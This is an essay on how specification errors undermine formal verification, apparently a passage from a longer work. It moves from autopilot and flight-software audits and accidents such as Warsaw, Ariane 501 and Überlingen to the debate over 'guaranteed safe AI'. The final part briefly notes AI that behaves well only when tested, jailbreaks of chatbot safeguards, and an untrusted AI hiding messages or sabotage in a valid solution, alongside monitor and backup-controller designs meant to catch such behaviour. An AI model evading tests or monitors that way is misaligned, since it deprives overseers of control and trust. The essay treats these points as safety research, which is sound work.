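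The second counterexample concerned "roll hold", an autopilot mode that keeps the aircraft's bank angle constant. If the aircraft is banked by more than 30 degrees when the mode engages, the autopilot must hold 30 degrees in the same direction. The team used FRET, a NASA tool that translates restricted English into logic and displays what the result means, but still needed three attempts to formalise this requirement. Their first formula applied only at the moment its whole condition became true. They noticed this when FRET's simulator displayed a run that they had meant to exclude but that satisfied the formula. The second formula applied whenever the condition was true, so it wasn't limited to the moment the mode engaged.

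Kind 2 refuted the third formula. In its counterexample, the aircraft is level at one step and banked by 90 degrees 0.025 seconds later, when the mode engages. No real aircraft rolls that fast. The autopilot holds 0 degrees instead of 30 because it uses the angle from the previous step. When the team changed the requirement to "hold the previous angle", the proof succeeded.

Mavridou and colleagues nevertheless blame the model, rightly, because the changed requirement no longer contains the 30-degree limit. The successful proof implies that an aircraft banked steadily at 45 degrees would stay at 45, when the original requirement is 30. An engineer who adjusts requirements until they match the model can end up with this kind of valid proof.

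Nejati and colleagues had formalised the same sentence as "whenever the bank angle is above 30, the held angle is 30". Mavridou and colleagues object that this leaves out the moment of engagement. As they quote it, the formula also doesn't constrain the held angle when the aircraft banks the other way. Nejati and colleagues list about 60 requirements for the ten models, while Mavridou and colleagues list 74.

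The audit also found that the model could never reach one of the modes the team had specified for an autopilot, so every requirement about that mode would hold vacuously.

### Flight software at Rockwell Collins

Rockwell Collins, a maker of aircraft electronics, tried formal methods on its own products for about twenty years. One project concerned a flight guidance system, which compares an aircraft's position, speed and attitude with the desired ones and computes commands to reduce the difference. The team turned the system's relatively mature English requirements into more than 300 formal properties and checked these against a model of about 160 pages. Heimdahl reports in *A Case for Specification Validation* that the team had to modify virtually all of the English requirements because of the proofs.

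Heimdahl describes a requirement that nobody had found controversial, which said that pressing the HDG switch turns on Heading Select mode if it is off. The model checker found that this can fail in two cases. A higher-priority event may arrive at the same moment as the switch press. The system also has two copies, one for each side of the aircraft, and the inactive copy does not respond to the switch. The existing product handled both cases correctly, so only the written requirement was wrong.

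The programmers evidently knew what the text left out. Heimdahl uses the term "collateral validation" for the way people who design, code and test a system by hand notice and fill gaps in its specification, which a code generator does not do. He believes that a program derived automatically from the 300 properties would have been "grossly incorrect" by the customers' real needs. A specification mistake that is harmless when people write the controller can therefore be dangerous when a synthesis tool writes it.

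Other projects at the company have more exact counts, which come from Miller, Whalen and Cofer (2010), in *Software Model Checking Takes Off*, and from Miller, in *Lessons From Twenty Years of Industrial Formal Methods*:

| System | Properties | Errors found | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance (Heimdahl) | over 300 | no total | virtually all English requirements changed |
| FCS 5000, mode logic for business and regional jets | – | 26, of which the model checker found 17 | early version of the design |
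| Window Manager, which routes data to cockpit displays | 563 | 98 | early versions of the design |
| Redundancy management for an unmanned aircraft | 62 | 12 | 6 in the design, 2 in the requirements, 3 not yet implemented, 1 duplicate |
| Effector Blender, which commands an unmanned aircraft's control surfaces | – | 5 | design |

Only the redundancy project has a full breakdown, and only 2 of its 12 errors led to a change in the requirements. This seems to contradict Heimdahl, probably because the two reports count different things. Heimdahl includes every clarification the team made while writing and proving the properties. The table's other rows count errors that remained once there was a property to check.

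In the same project, a separate team tested the software against the same requirements and found no errors. Miller and colleagues caution that the testing was not comprehensive. The published accounts differ on how much time it took. According to one, the testers spent almost half as much time as the verifiers; according to the other, they spent almost 50% more.

A requirement can change before anybody checks it, as happened with the Effector Blender. Its requirements described the software and the aircraft together, which the model checker could not handle. After consulting the designers, the team replaced this closed-loop requirement with an open-loop property and checked limits on the commands to the six control surfaces.

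### Requirements that no controller can meet

A tool can find a conflict like the one between standby and normal operation without a model of the controller. It can check that the requirements are consistent, meaning that at least one course of events satisfies them all. A stronger check is for realisability, meaning that some controller could satisfy them all whatever its environment does.

Mavridou, Katis and colleagues (2021), in *From Partial to Global Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, define realisability through "viable" states, from which the controller can always continue. If $s$ is the current state, $a$ an input, $s'$ the next state, $A$ the assumptions and $G$ the requirements for a single step, then

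$$\textit{viable}(s) = \forall a.\ \bigl(A(s,a) \rightarrow \exists s'.\ G(s,a,s') \wedge \textit{viable}(s')\bigr)$$

A state is viable if, for every input that the assumptions allow, some response meets the requirements and leads to another viable state. A specification is realisable if at least one permitted starting state is viable.

One example is a specification for a machine that mixes liquids, with twelve requirements and no assumptions. Under one requirement, the controller must open the inlet valve at once if the start button is pressed while the liquid is below the first mark. Under another, it must close that valve at once if the emergency button is pressed. If both buttons are pressed at the same instant while the liquid is below the first mark, no controller can comply. The two requirements are consistent, because both can be met when the buttons are not pressed together, but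 they are not realisable, because no controller can meet both for every possible input.

Checking a large specification as a whole can take too long, so Mavridou and Katis's team split it into groups of requirements that have no outputs in common. They prove that the specification is realisable exactly when every group is, provided that the assumptions concern only the inputs. The mixer's requirements fall into six groups. The conflict is in the inlet valve group, so the engineer has to look at only three of the twelve requirements.

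The engineer can remove the conflict by giving the emergency button priority, giving the start button priority, or assuming that nobody ever presses both. All three make these two requirements compatible and pass the check, but an engineer who knows the purpose of an emergency button would choose the first.

Medical pumps are an obvious candidate for such checks. The US Food and Drug Administration counted 87 recalls of infusion pumps from 2005 to 2009. *From Textual to Formal Requirements* (Martins, 2024) describes a case study on a low-cost insulin pump under development with a Brazilian company. The study translated the pump's requirements from ordinary language into Spectra, a specification language for synthesis whose tools can check realisability.

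Pump requirements can also have faults that no realisability check detects. One sample requirement in the Software Engineering Center's *Requirements on the Physical Side of Cyber Physical Systems* (2014) is that the pump must raise an alarm if it *senses* a blockage upstream. A pump with a dead sensor satisfies this, since it never senses anything. The slides treat the general problem as one of where the system's boundary lies. If the requirement is about the blockage itself, the engineers must also assume that the sensor detects blockages, and somebody has to test that assumption.

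### Errors that the audits would not have counted

Most of these figures come from people demonstrating their own tools. The Rockwell Collins engineers chose projects that suited model checking and examined early drafts, while the Lockheed Martin models contained deliberately planted faults. The results are good evidence that first drafts are often wrong and that checking improves them, but they don't give an error rate for the specifications of finished products.

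The method also rarely catches requirements that are too weak. A model checker reports a violation when a requirement is stricter than the design, as with the HDG switch, but a requirement that is too weak passes. Miller and colleagues write that checking even a few properties finds errors and checking more finds more, but that there seem to be no criteria for when a set of properties is complete.

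In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, which are programs that run on several computers at once, and found 16 bugs. Eleven were in unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. None was in the verified protocols themselves. Kobeissi found a similar distribution of bugs for two cryptographic libraries.

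In both studies, most of the known errors were outside the verified part, and a substantial minority were in the specification used for the proof. These are shares of the errors people found, so they don't measure how many specifications were wrong. Neither study concerns controllers. A controller's specification also has to describe a physical plant, so there is more to get wrong.

### What aviation and road-vehicle standards require

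Heimdahl complained in 2008 that certification standards such as DO-178B, then the main standard for software in civil aircraft, dealt almost exclusively with verification. DO-178B's successor, DO-178C, came out in 2011 with a supplement on formal methods, DO-333. Miller mentions the supplement's condition that developers must have a verification tool "qualified" if they rely on it to meet the standard's objectives. Under DO-333, developers must also justify the assumptions behind each formal analysis and confirm by review that each formal property correctly expresses the requirement it came from.

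Such a review could have caught the roll-hold formula that left out the moment of engagement. It would not have caught the mistake about the HDG switch, because the first formula faithfully translated an incomplete English sentence. The review also depends on people reading formulas, which participants in the capture-the-flag experiment did badly.

The most thorough review that Miller describes was of the AAMP7G, a processor that must keep top-secret and unclassified data apart. Evaluators from the US National Security Agency first examined whether the separation theorem was the right one. They then reviewed every function in the formal specification and accounted for each line of the trusted microcode. Finally, the certification authorities reran the proof with their own trusted copy of the prover. That much care is feasible for one central theorem, but the Window Manager had 563 properties,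 which its developers rechecked after every design change.

ISO 21448 (2022) covers road vehicle hazards that arise although nothing has broken. One cause is an "insufficiency of specification", in which the specification, perhaps because it is incomplete, contributes to dangerous behaviour under certain triggering conditions. For example, a specification might omit how a car should brake on a wet road, in which case rain is the triggering condition. The standard distinguishes this from a performance insufficiency, which is a technical limit such as a sensor's range. A car has a performance insufficiency if its specification covers wet roads but its sensors can't detect them.

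Engineers who follow ISO 21448 look for triggering conditions through analysis, simulation and driving. They sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known, and try to shrink the group that is both hazardous and unknown. Nobody can prove that this group is empty, so the standard calls for evidence that the remaining risk is acceptably low.

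## Accidents in which software did what was specified

Car makers following ISO 21448 try to identify, before anyone gets hurt, the conditions under which a specification leads to danger, whereas accident investigators identify them afterwards, sometimes with a second-by-second record of what the software did. Four cases from aviation and spaceflight are documented well enough to compare the software's behavior with its developers' assumptions.

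### Warsaw, 1993

A landing airliner slows down with wheel brakes, thrust reversers, which direct engine thrust forwards, and ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift and so press the wheels onto the runway. Spoilers and reversers can be deadly in the air. In 1991 a reverser that opened in flight brought down a Boeing 767 over Thailand. The Airbus A320 therefore keeps both locked until its sensors indicate that it has landed. Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994) gives the conditions:

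- The spoilers extend if the shock absorbers on both main legs are compressed, which takes a load of at least 6,300 kilograms on each, or if the wheels on both legs turn faster than 72 knots.
- The reversers deploy only if both shock absorbers are compressed.
- The wheel brakes don't depend on the shock absorbers, but the wheels on both legs must be turning fast enough.

The pilots could not override the conditions for the spoilers and reversers.

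On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 from Frankfurt approached Warsaw with 70 people on board while a cold front crossed the airport. Other crews had reported windshear (a sudden change in the wind), for which Lufthansa's manual allowed up to 20 knots of extra speed. The tower reported a wind from ahead and to the right, but its data were out of date. By touchdown the aircraft had a tailwind of about 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilot landed with the aircraft banked to the right to counter the crosswind.

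| Time | Distance along the 2,800 m runway | Ground speed | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15:33:48 | 770 m | 170 knots | right leg on the ground |
| 15:33:52 | 1,112 m | 164 knots | pilot selects reverse thrust |
| 15:33:57 | 1,525 m | 154 knots | left shock absorber compressed |
| 15:33:59 | 1,680 m | 148 knots | spoilers fully extended |
| 15:34:02 | 1,900 m | 132 knots | reversers at full power |
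| 15:34:19 | 2,800 m | 72 knots | end of the runway |

Ninety metres later the aircraft hit an embankment and caught fire. The captain in the right-hand seat and one passenger died.

The left shock absorber compressed nine seconds late, mainly because of the aircraft's speed and bank. The aircraft crossed the start of the runway almost 30 knots faster than its weight required, so its wings kept carrying much of that weight after the right leg had touched down. The commission thinks the bounce of the right leg gave the crew the false impression that both legs were down.

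The wheel-speed condition could have released the spoilers earlier, but it didn't. By 15:33:51 the aircraft was banked less than one degree, so the left wheels may already have been brushing the runway. On a dry surface they would probably have spun up quickly. But the runway was covered in water, and the commission believes the tyres were aquaplaning (sliding on a film of water), perhaps from the start. Even after both legs were firmly down, the wheels took about four more seconds to turn fast enough for the brakes to work.

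In *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, Leyman (1996) points out that nobody can judge whether such effects mattered without numbers. The commission's figures allow a rough estimate. It calculates that the aircraft needed about 310 metres more runway, so it would have taken 1,585 metres to stop from 154 knots, its speed when both legs were down. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so stopping from 170 knots, its speed when the right leg touched, would have taken about 1,930 metres. At that point, 2,030 metres of runway remained. If the braking systems had started to respond then and worked equally well, the aircraft would have stopped about 100 metres before the end of the runway, so the nine-second delay probably made the difference, though only just.

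### The braking logic as an entailment

The spoiler logic fits the form $W, C \vdash R$, in which assumptions and controller together entail the requirement. Let $g$ mean that the aircraft is on the runway, $s$ that the sensors meet one of the two conditions, and $u$ that the spoilers are available. With a double arrow for "exactly when", we have

$$W:\ g \leftrightarrow s \qquad C:\ u \leftrightarrow s \qquad R:\ u \leftrightarrow g$$

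$W$ and $C$ together imply $R$, because they make both sides of $R$ equivalent to $s$. At 15:33:52 the right leg was on the runway but the sensor readings met neither condition, so $g$ was true and $s$ was false. The software kept the spoilers locked, as $C$ requires, so $C$ was true. $R$ failed because $W$ was false.

$W$ combines two claims. The first is that the sensors meet a condition only if the aircraft is on the runway. This protects passengers in flight, and it held throughout. The second is that the sensors always meet a condition when the aircraft is on the runway, and this failed. A designer can make the second claim more likely to hold by lowering the 6,300-kilogram threshold or accepting a signal from one leg, but either change could make the first claim false, for example if the aircraft touches down on one wheel and bounces back into the air.

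The meaning of $g$ is also unclear for those nine seconds. An aircraft with one leg on the ground and its wings still carrying most of its weight is neither flying nor properly landed. Somebody has to decide whether the word "runway" in the requirement covers this state, and no sensor or proof can settle that.

The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw attributes the accident to the crew's decisions and says that the aircraft's design also affected their actions. It says the crew could and should have abandoned the landing, and recommends that the manufacturer study a way for pilots to use spoilers and reversers in an emergency regardless of what the sensors indicate. Its report doesn't mention formal verification of the braking logic, so the accident is evidence of how a specification can fail rather than of a failed proof.

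### Ariane 501

The first Ariane 5 rocket broke up and exploded on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. The system's software came almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

Part of that software aligns the system's sensors before lift-off and has no use afterwards. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds into the flight so that engineers could restart an interrupted countdown without waiting 45 minutes for a new alignment. They had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

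The alignment software calculates a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed and converts it into a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 builds up horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 37 seconds into the sequence, the number became too large and the conversion caused an error. The processor then shut down, as the specification required after any such error. The backup unit had shut down a fraction of a second earlier because it ran the same software. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

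At least two assumptions were false. One was that the number would stay small, as it had on Ariane 4. The other was that errors come from random hardware faults. Shutting down a faulty unit is sensible if the backup is healthy, but a design error affects both units. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board writes that the supplier was "only following the specification given to it".

The engineers had analysed every operation that might cause such an error, including this conversion, and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, partly to limit the processor's workload, and left out the other three because they believed that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check this belief. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The tests followed the specification,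 so they left it out too, and simulations of the whole flight used a software model instead of the real units. When investigators later ran the software with data from the actual flight, it failed in the same way.

The board describes analyses, reviews and tests, but no formal proof. A proof that the conversion never overflows would have needed an upper limit on the number being converted. The proof would have succeeded with a limit taken from Ariane 4's trajectory, and it would have remained valid when the software moved to a rocket that exceeds that limit. It would have failed if no limit had been given, and somebody would have had to ask what the limit was. That question would have helped, because the board says the amount of documentation had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers. The board recommends that engineers identify every implicit assumption in the code and include trajectory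 data in specifications.

### Mars Polar Lander

The Ariane specification never included the necessary information. For the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999, engineers included the necessary information in one specification but left it out of the next.

The lander descended on rocket engines that had to stop as soon as it touched the ground. Each of its three legs carried a magnetic sensor to detect touchdown. The legs unfolded more than a kilometre above the ground, and the jolt could produce a false signal. Under the system requirements, the software was not to use the sensors until the lander was 12 metres above the surface, but the software requirements omitted this restriction. The software could therefore record a false signal when the legs unfolded and act on it when the final part of the descent began. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars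 Missions*, the engines probably shut down about 130 feet up, and the lander hit the ground at about 50 miles per hour.

The newspaper calls this explanation almost certain, but SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* reports that the review board had found "compelling evidence" for a premature shutdown but no flight data to confirm it. The board could not rule out other causes, such as a landing site that no lander would have survived or micrometeoroid damage to the heat shield.

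If the explanation is right, this mistake was easier to catch than the one on Ariane. An engineer could have found it without knowing about the jolt, by trying to derive the system requirement from the software requirement. The derivation would have failed because the software requirement omitted the 12-metre restriction. Neither published account mentions a formal proof of the landing software, so this case too concerns a specification rather than a proof. A proof that the software met its own requirements would have missed the error, since both lacked the restriction.

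### TCAS II and the collision at Überlingen

When two aircraft are on a collision course, TCAS II, the predecessor of ACAS X, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend. In the early 1990s, Nancy Leveson's research group wrote its requirements in RSML, a formal language based on state machines. Heimdahl and Leveson then checked whether the requirements prescribe a response to every situation and never prescribe conflicting responses. William Chan and colleagues ran a model checker on part of a preliminary version of the requirements.

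On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev 154 and a Boeing 757, both equipped with the collision avoidance system TCAS II, collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, and all 71 people on board died. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), reconstructs the last minute. Both aircraft were at about 36,000 feet. The air traffic controller noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev to descend. At 21:34:56 TCAS advised the Boeing to descend, because it was about 50 feet lower, and the Tupolev to climb. The Boeing's crew followed the advice, but the Tupolev's crew kept to the controller's instruction. Both aircraft descended at almost the same rate. At 21:35:10 TCAS advised the Boeing to descend faster, and at 21:35:24 it advised the Tupolev to climb faster. The aircraft collided at 21:35:32.

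The version of TCAS II on both aircraft could reverse its advice in such a situation, by telling the Boeing to climb and the Tupolev to descend. It required four conditions:

1. The reversed advice must lead to a larger predicted vertical distance than the original advice, and to more than 100 feet.
2. The aircraft must already be more than 100 feet apart vertically in the new direction.
3. At least 9 seconds must have passed since the original advice.
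4. At least 4 seconds must remain before the predicted collision.

The time limits alone would have allowed a reversal from 21:35:05 to 21:35:28, but according to the BFU, the conditions were not met, so TCAS never issued one. The obvious obstacle is the second condition, which required the Tupolev to be more than 100 feet below the Boeing. Eight seconds before the collision, the two were still less than 100 feet apart in altitude. The condition works if an aircraft that does not follow its advisory soon passes clearly through the other's altitude, but it fails if both descend at nearly the same altitude. A critic in FlightGlobal found it hard to imagine a situation in which a reversal would have been more appropriate.

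The designers had a good reason for these conditions, since frequent reversals would make pilots distrust the system. The checks by Heimdahl and Leveson would not have revealed the problem either. A rule that withholds a reversal until the gap exceeds 100 feet is complete and consistent, because it prescribes exactly one response to every situation. Finding the fault requires a closed-loop analysis of what happens to two aircraft when one crew does the opposite of what it is told, which a check of the logic alone does not provide. The collision is therefore evidence that a formally written specification can contain a dangerous rule, but it does not refute anything these checks had established.

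The original advice would have worked if both crews had followed it, and the BFU explains why one did not. TCAS relies on crews obeying its advice even when a controller contradicts it, but the official rules did not make this clear. International rules left pilots free to use their own judgement. The Tupolev's operations manual prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice in one place but elsewhere ranked controllers' instructions among the most important means of avoiding a collision. The assumption that pilots would obey TCAS was therefore false partly because of the rules and manual they had been given.

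In *Improving the Resolution Advisory Reversal Logic*, Zeitlin, Arino and Kuchar describe how European analysts reported the weakness and proposed a change, which a team of experts then examined. An early proposal would have improved only half of the cases in one class of encounters, because when both aircraft have TCAS, only the one with the lower transponder address may start a reversal and the other adapts. A revised proposal became part of version 7.1 of TCAS II, which monitors whether each aircraft follows its advice and can reverse the advice even if the two aircraft stay within 100 feet of each other.

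### Hindsight and selection

A false assumption is much easier to see after an accident. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people who know how an event turned out overestimate how predictable it was. Anyone who reads about Ariane 501 today knows which of the seven variables to worry about, but the engineers saw seven candidates and had an argument for each of the three they left unprotected. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board notes that reviews in such a programme deal successfully with thousands of problems and potential failures. It still criticises the reviews, fairly, because a test with the new trajectory was feasible and would have exposed the fault. This criticism is stronger than saying the engineers should have seen the fault, because they could have run the test without knowing where the fault was.

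It is also hard to see in hindsight what a rule has prevented. The A320's lock on its spoilers and reversers looks like a mistake in the Warsaw accident, but nobody investigates a flight on which the lock keeps a reverser shut at 30,000 feet.

These four accidents can't show how many specifications contain a false assumption, or how often one causes harm, because investigators write long reports about accidents and very few about flights on which a false assumption did no harm. The aircraft that crashed in Warsaw had completed 6,721 flights, and Ariane 4 flew with the same unprotected conversion without such a failure. The accidents also can't show what share of software accidents come from specifications, since they were chosen because the software largely followed its specification.

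Even a complete list of accidents would be hard to interpret. Suppose nine out of ten software accidents came from wrong specifications and one from a coding error. This could mean that specifications are usually bad. It could also mean that testing removes nearly all coding errors before the software enters service but misses specification errors, because testers take their expected results from the same specification, as they did for Ariane 5.

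To measure how well proofs protect against accidents, researchers would need to compare how often verified controllers fail per hour of service with how often unverified ones doing similar work fail.

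## The dispute over AI safety by proof

Some AI researchers want to extend such proofs from brakes and autopilots to AI systems that may become more capable than the people who supervise them. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) grouped several of these plans under the name "guaranteed safe AI". Clark Barrett, one of its 17 authors, had also worked on Reluplex, the verifier for the aircraft networks.

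Dalrymple and colleagues start from the limits of testing. Testers examined ChatGPT for several months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A future system might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. They compare this situation with early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

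### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three components. The world model describes mathematically what would happen after any given output of the AI system. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The world model contains the assumptions and the safety specification is the requirement, so the guarantee is conditional in the same way as the car's.

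The AI system's output takes effect only if it passes the verifier's checks, so nobody has to understand how the system works internally.

The specification should express how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model has to cover every future effect relevant to the specification, and where it can't be exact, it should allow for more outcomes than will really occur. The verifier has to give a quantitative guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of a violation. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and regard only the top three levels as strong. At level 8, the verifier can calculate how much of the system's possible behaviour it has not yet covered. At level 9, it gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, and at level 10, the proof is also short enough for people to read.

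They rank the other two components as well:

| Level | World model | Safety specification |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none; assumptions are implicit in the training data | none |
| 1 | a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | human judges assess the system |
| 2 | a learned generator of causal models, which people test against known scientific models | ordinary language, interpreted by an AI system that nobody can inspect |
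| 3 | causal models that experts have fully audited | handwritten, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise |
| 4 | models proved to be sound simplifications of the laws of physics | logic, with neural networks standing for some human concepts |
| 5 | none; the specification must hold in every possible world | parts written by AI, all audited by people |
| 6 | | handwritten, for comprehensive properties that are hard to formalise |
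| 7 | | everything people might want, in all contexts |

The ranking reflects how much safety each approach would provide if it succeeded, so a particular model can rank high and still be false. Dalrymple and colleagues put handwritten world models at level 4 or 5, which seems generous. The car's braking model is handwritten, but nobody has derived its braking rate from the laws of physics, and the model is false on a wet road. No moving car could meet $p \le S$ at level 5, because in some possible worlds an obstacle appears one metre ahead.

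### What the proposal concedes

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that a formal measure of harm can match people's judgement in ordinary situations but diverge from it when an AI system optimises for the measure. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. The better the system is at optimising, the more accurate the specification has to be. Learning the specification from human behaviour doesn't remove the difficulty, because most kinds of data are compatible with several different sets of preferences, no matter how much is collected.

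One of their precautions is to require specifications that a system can satisfy completely, so that it gains nothing by optimizing further. The requirement $p \le S$ has this property, but a score that rises with the distance to the obstacle lacks it unless somebody caps the score.

The world model can also be wrong. Suppose it is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, and a proof shows that the system satisfies the specification for $n$ steps. In the real world it then does so with probability at least

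$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

For a controller that acts ten times a second, with $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, this lower bound is about 96.5 per cent over an hour but only 42 per cent over a day. The true probability may be higher. Somebody has to supply $\varepsilon$, and the proof provides no way to check it.

Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want a monitor that checks for signs of a wrong world model while the system runs. They also want a trustworthy backup controller, because simply switching off the main one can be unsafe, as in a moving car. They suggest approving a system only for a limited period, after which it must pass verification again or go into a safe mode.

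### The critics

Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can turn the relevant parts of the world into symbols accurately enough. His example is the Perseverance rover's 2021 landing on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to find faults in the design of the landing computer, but they proved nothing about the descent or about a defective transistor. According to an analysis he cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk of failure on a Mars mission.

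He draws a similar conclusion from bridges, drones and driverless cars. Structural engineers calculate how likely a bridge is to fail, but they call the result an estimate, not a guarantee. A proof that a drone can't crash would be worth a lot of money, so if such proofs were practical, someone would probably be selling drones with them.

Biology is harder still. The proposal's examples include a system that verifies that a DNA sequence's risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson replies that precisely predicting a new virus's effect on a person would require simulating the whole body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, deliberately simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The body's initial state would also have to be measured, and a map of just one cubic millimetre of human brain takes up 1.4 petabytes.

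Dickson expects AI to help with finding proofs, but he thinks the hard part comes earlier, in modelling and specification. Experts have worked on those problems for decades, and he doubts that AI systems with the ability of human experts would make much difference. Much more capable systems might, but by then the danger would already have arrived. Buyers also need to know whether a proof describes the machine they are using, and somebody who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the computer that runs it.

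Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has argued that formal verification is overrated, attended the workshop that produced the proposal and was offered co-authorship. He supports formal tools as an addition to current practice. But he complains that supporters of guaranteed safe AI talk about closed, well-understood domains, which exclude ordinary language, when arguing that the approach is feasible, but switch to the need for guarantees on current and near-future AI when arguing that it is important. He doesn't believe anybody can build a conservative world model that still allows a useful conclusion, or verify a nontrivial safety property, and he wants to see a demonstration.

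He also thinks a real guarantee would make a runtime monitor pointless. This is his weakest objection, because the guarantee depends on assumptions and the monitor checks whether they hold, as ModelPlex does for the car. But it is a fair criticism of the name "guaranteed safe", since few people who hear it will expect the guarantee to depend on conditions that can change, such as dry weather.

### Ammann's reply

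Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, has answered both critics. She replies that a world model can be true without being exact. A model that implies only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees doesn't predict any particular temperature, but it is good enough if the danger begins at 60. Engineers can therefore often leave out the small-scale processes that Dickson wants to simulate.

She applies this to viruses. To guarantee that a virus can't infect people, she argues, it is enough to check that none of its proteins could get it into a human cell. This requires modelling each pair of viral and cell-surface proteins on a tiny patch of membrane. Because the check is conservative, it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

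This shrinks the calculation greatly, but it is sound only for harm that begins with a virus entering a cell in this way. Dickson had already mentioned that somebody could instead insert a harmful sequence directly into human DNA with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, suggests a simpler requirement for DNA synthesis machines, which is that they make only sequences on a list permitted by a biosafety board. That is much easier to verify, because the machine only has to compare a sequence with the list. The board would have to judge which sequences are harmless, and the proof would not cover its judgement.

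Ammann replies that specifications don't have to capture all human values. They can forbid certain states, much as $p \le S$ forbids certain positions, and engineers can specify good performance separately. Often the verifier doesn't need a full definition of safety. In the black-box simplex architecture, a capable but untrusted controller runs the plant while a simpler, trusted one stands by. The verifier only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the trusted controller could still bring the plant back to safety. The corrected safety controller of Selvaraj and colleagues follows the same principle, which works for a car because it has brakes. It is less clear what could restore safety once an AI system has given a patient bad advice.

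An untrusted AI system might also hide a message or an act of sabotage in a solution that meets the specification. Ammann would require a proof that no other solution meets it. The system could then choose only between giving the answer and withholding it, which conveys at most one bit of information. Few design problems have a single solution, so she would also accept a limit on how much information the choice of solution can carry.

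She proposes tying a proof to a particular machine with cryptographic authentication and hardware that reveals tampering. She admits that the hardware has to be trustworthy too.

Her most general reply is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and this one at least requires people to write them down. That is an advantage over a system whose designers can't say what they are relying on. But written assumptions help only if somebody notices the false ones, and people are poor at judging formal specifications.

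### Facts and scope

Much of the disagreement is about scope. Ammann recommends the approach for electrical grids, supply chains and securing software, but not for chatbots, systems dominated by chaotic dynamics, or problems that depend on what individual people do. Dickson also expects formal verification to make software and vehicles safer. Some of his criticism targets stronger claims that Max Tegmark and Omohundro made in 2023. He objects to promises of a zero failure rate, but Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly accept guarantees that only limit the probability of failure.

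However, the broad version of the proposal that the critics describe does appear in the 2024 examples, which include a household robot that ensures no harm comes to people, a medical adviser that relies on a model of the human body, and a system that stabilises the climate. The robot, at least, has to deal with individual people at home. Hatfield-Dodds is therefore right that the case for the approach moves between a modest version and an ambitious one.

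The two sides also disagree about a matter of fact, which is whether useful conservative models exist for systems that involve people. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the verifier to check every case. Anyone can make such a model sound by making the list long enough, but it may then rule out everything useful. Suppose a car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and the model lets any pedestrian step into the road at any moment. When a pedestrian is standing at the kerb one metre ahead of the bumper, the car can travel at no more than

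$$\sqrt{2 \cdot 8 \cdot 1} = 4$$

metres per second, or about 14 kilometres per hour, even if it reacts instantly. The engineer can allow a higher speed by assuming that pedestrians don't step out without warning, but some of them do.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system can be a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that sufficiently accurate world models must then be possible. This may be true, but people might still be unable to understand such a model. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves doubt that a model of human behaviour can be both highly accurate and interpretable.

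Accurate prediction may not be enough either. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, distinguishes predicting what is likely to happen from working out what would happen if conditions changed. Suppose a model learns from drivers who slow down in fog, and its data therefore show no more accidents in fog than in sunshine. It may predict those drivers' accidents well and still be badly wrong about a controller that does not slow down. Zou writes that learned world models usually leave out the assumptions and operating limits that a safety argument depends on. This is a problem for levels 1 and 2 of the ranking, where machine learning supplies the model.

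The other factual disagreement is about timing. Ammann expects AI to help people write world models soon enough to matter, and Dickson does not. Good results in theorem proving don't settle this, because Dickson already accepts that AI will get better at proofs.

### ARIA's programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that Dalrymple led at first, is the obvious place to look for the demonstration that Hatfield-Dodds wants. It began in 2024 and aimed to build a "gatekeeper" that would let advanced AI act in safety-critical domains only with a quantitative guarantee. The applications that ARIA considered that year included aircraft dynamics and robots working near people. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine research teams were working on the applications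 by April 2025.

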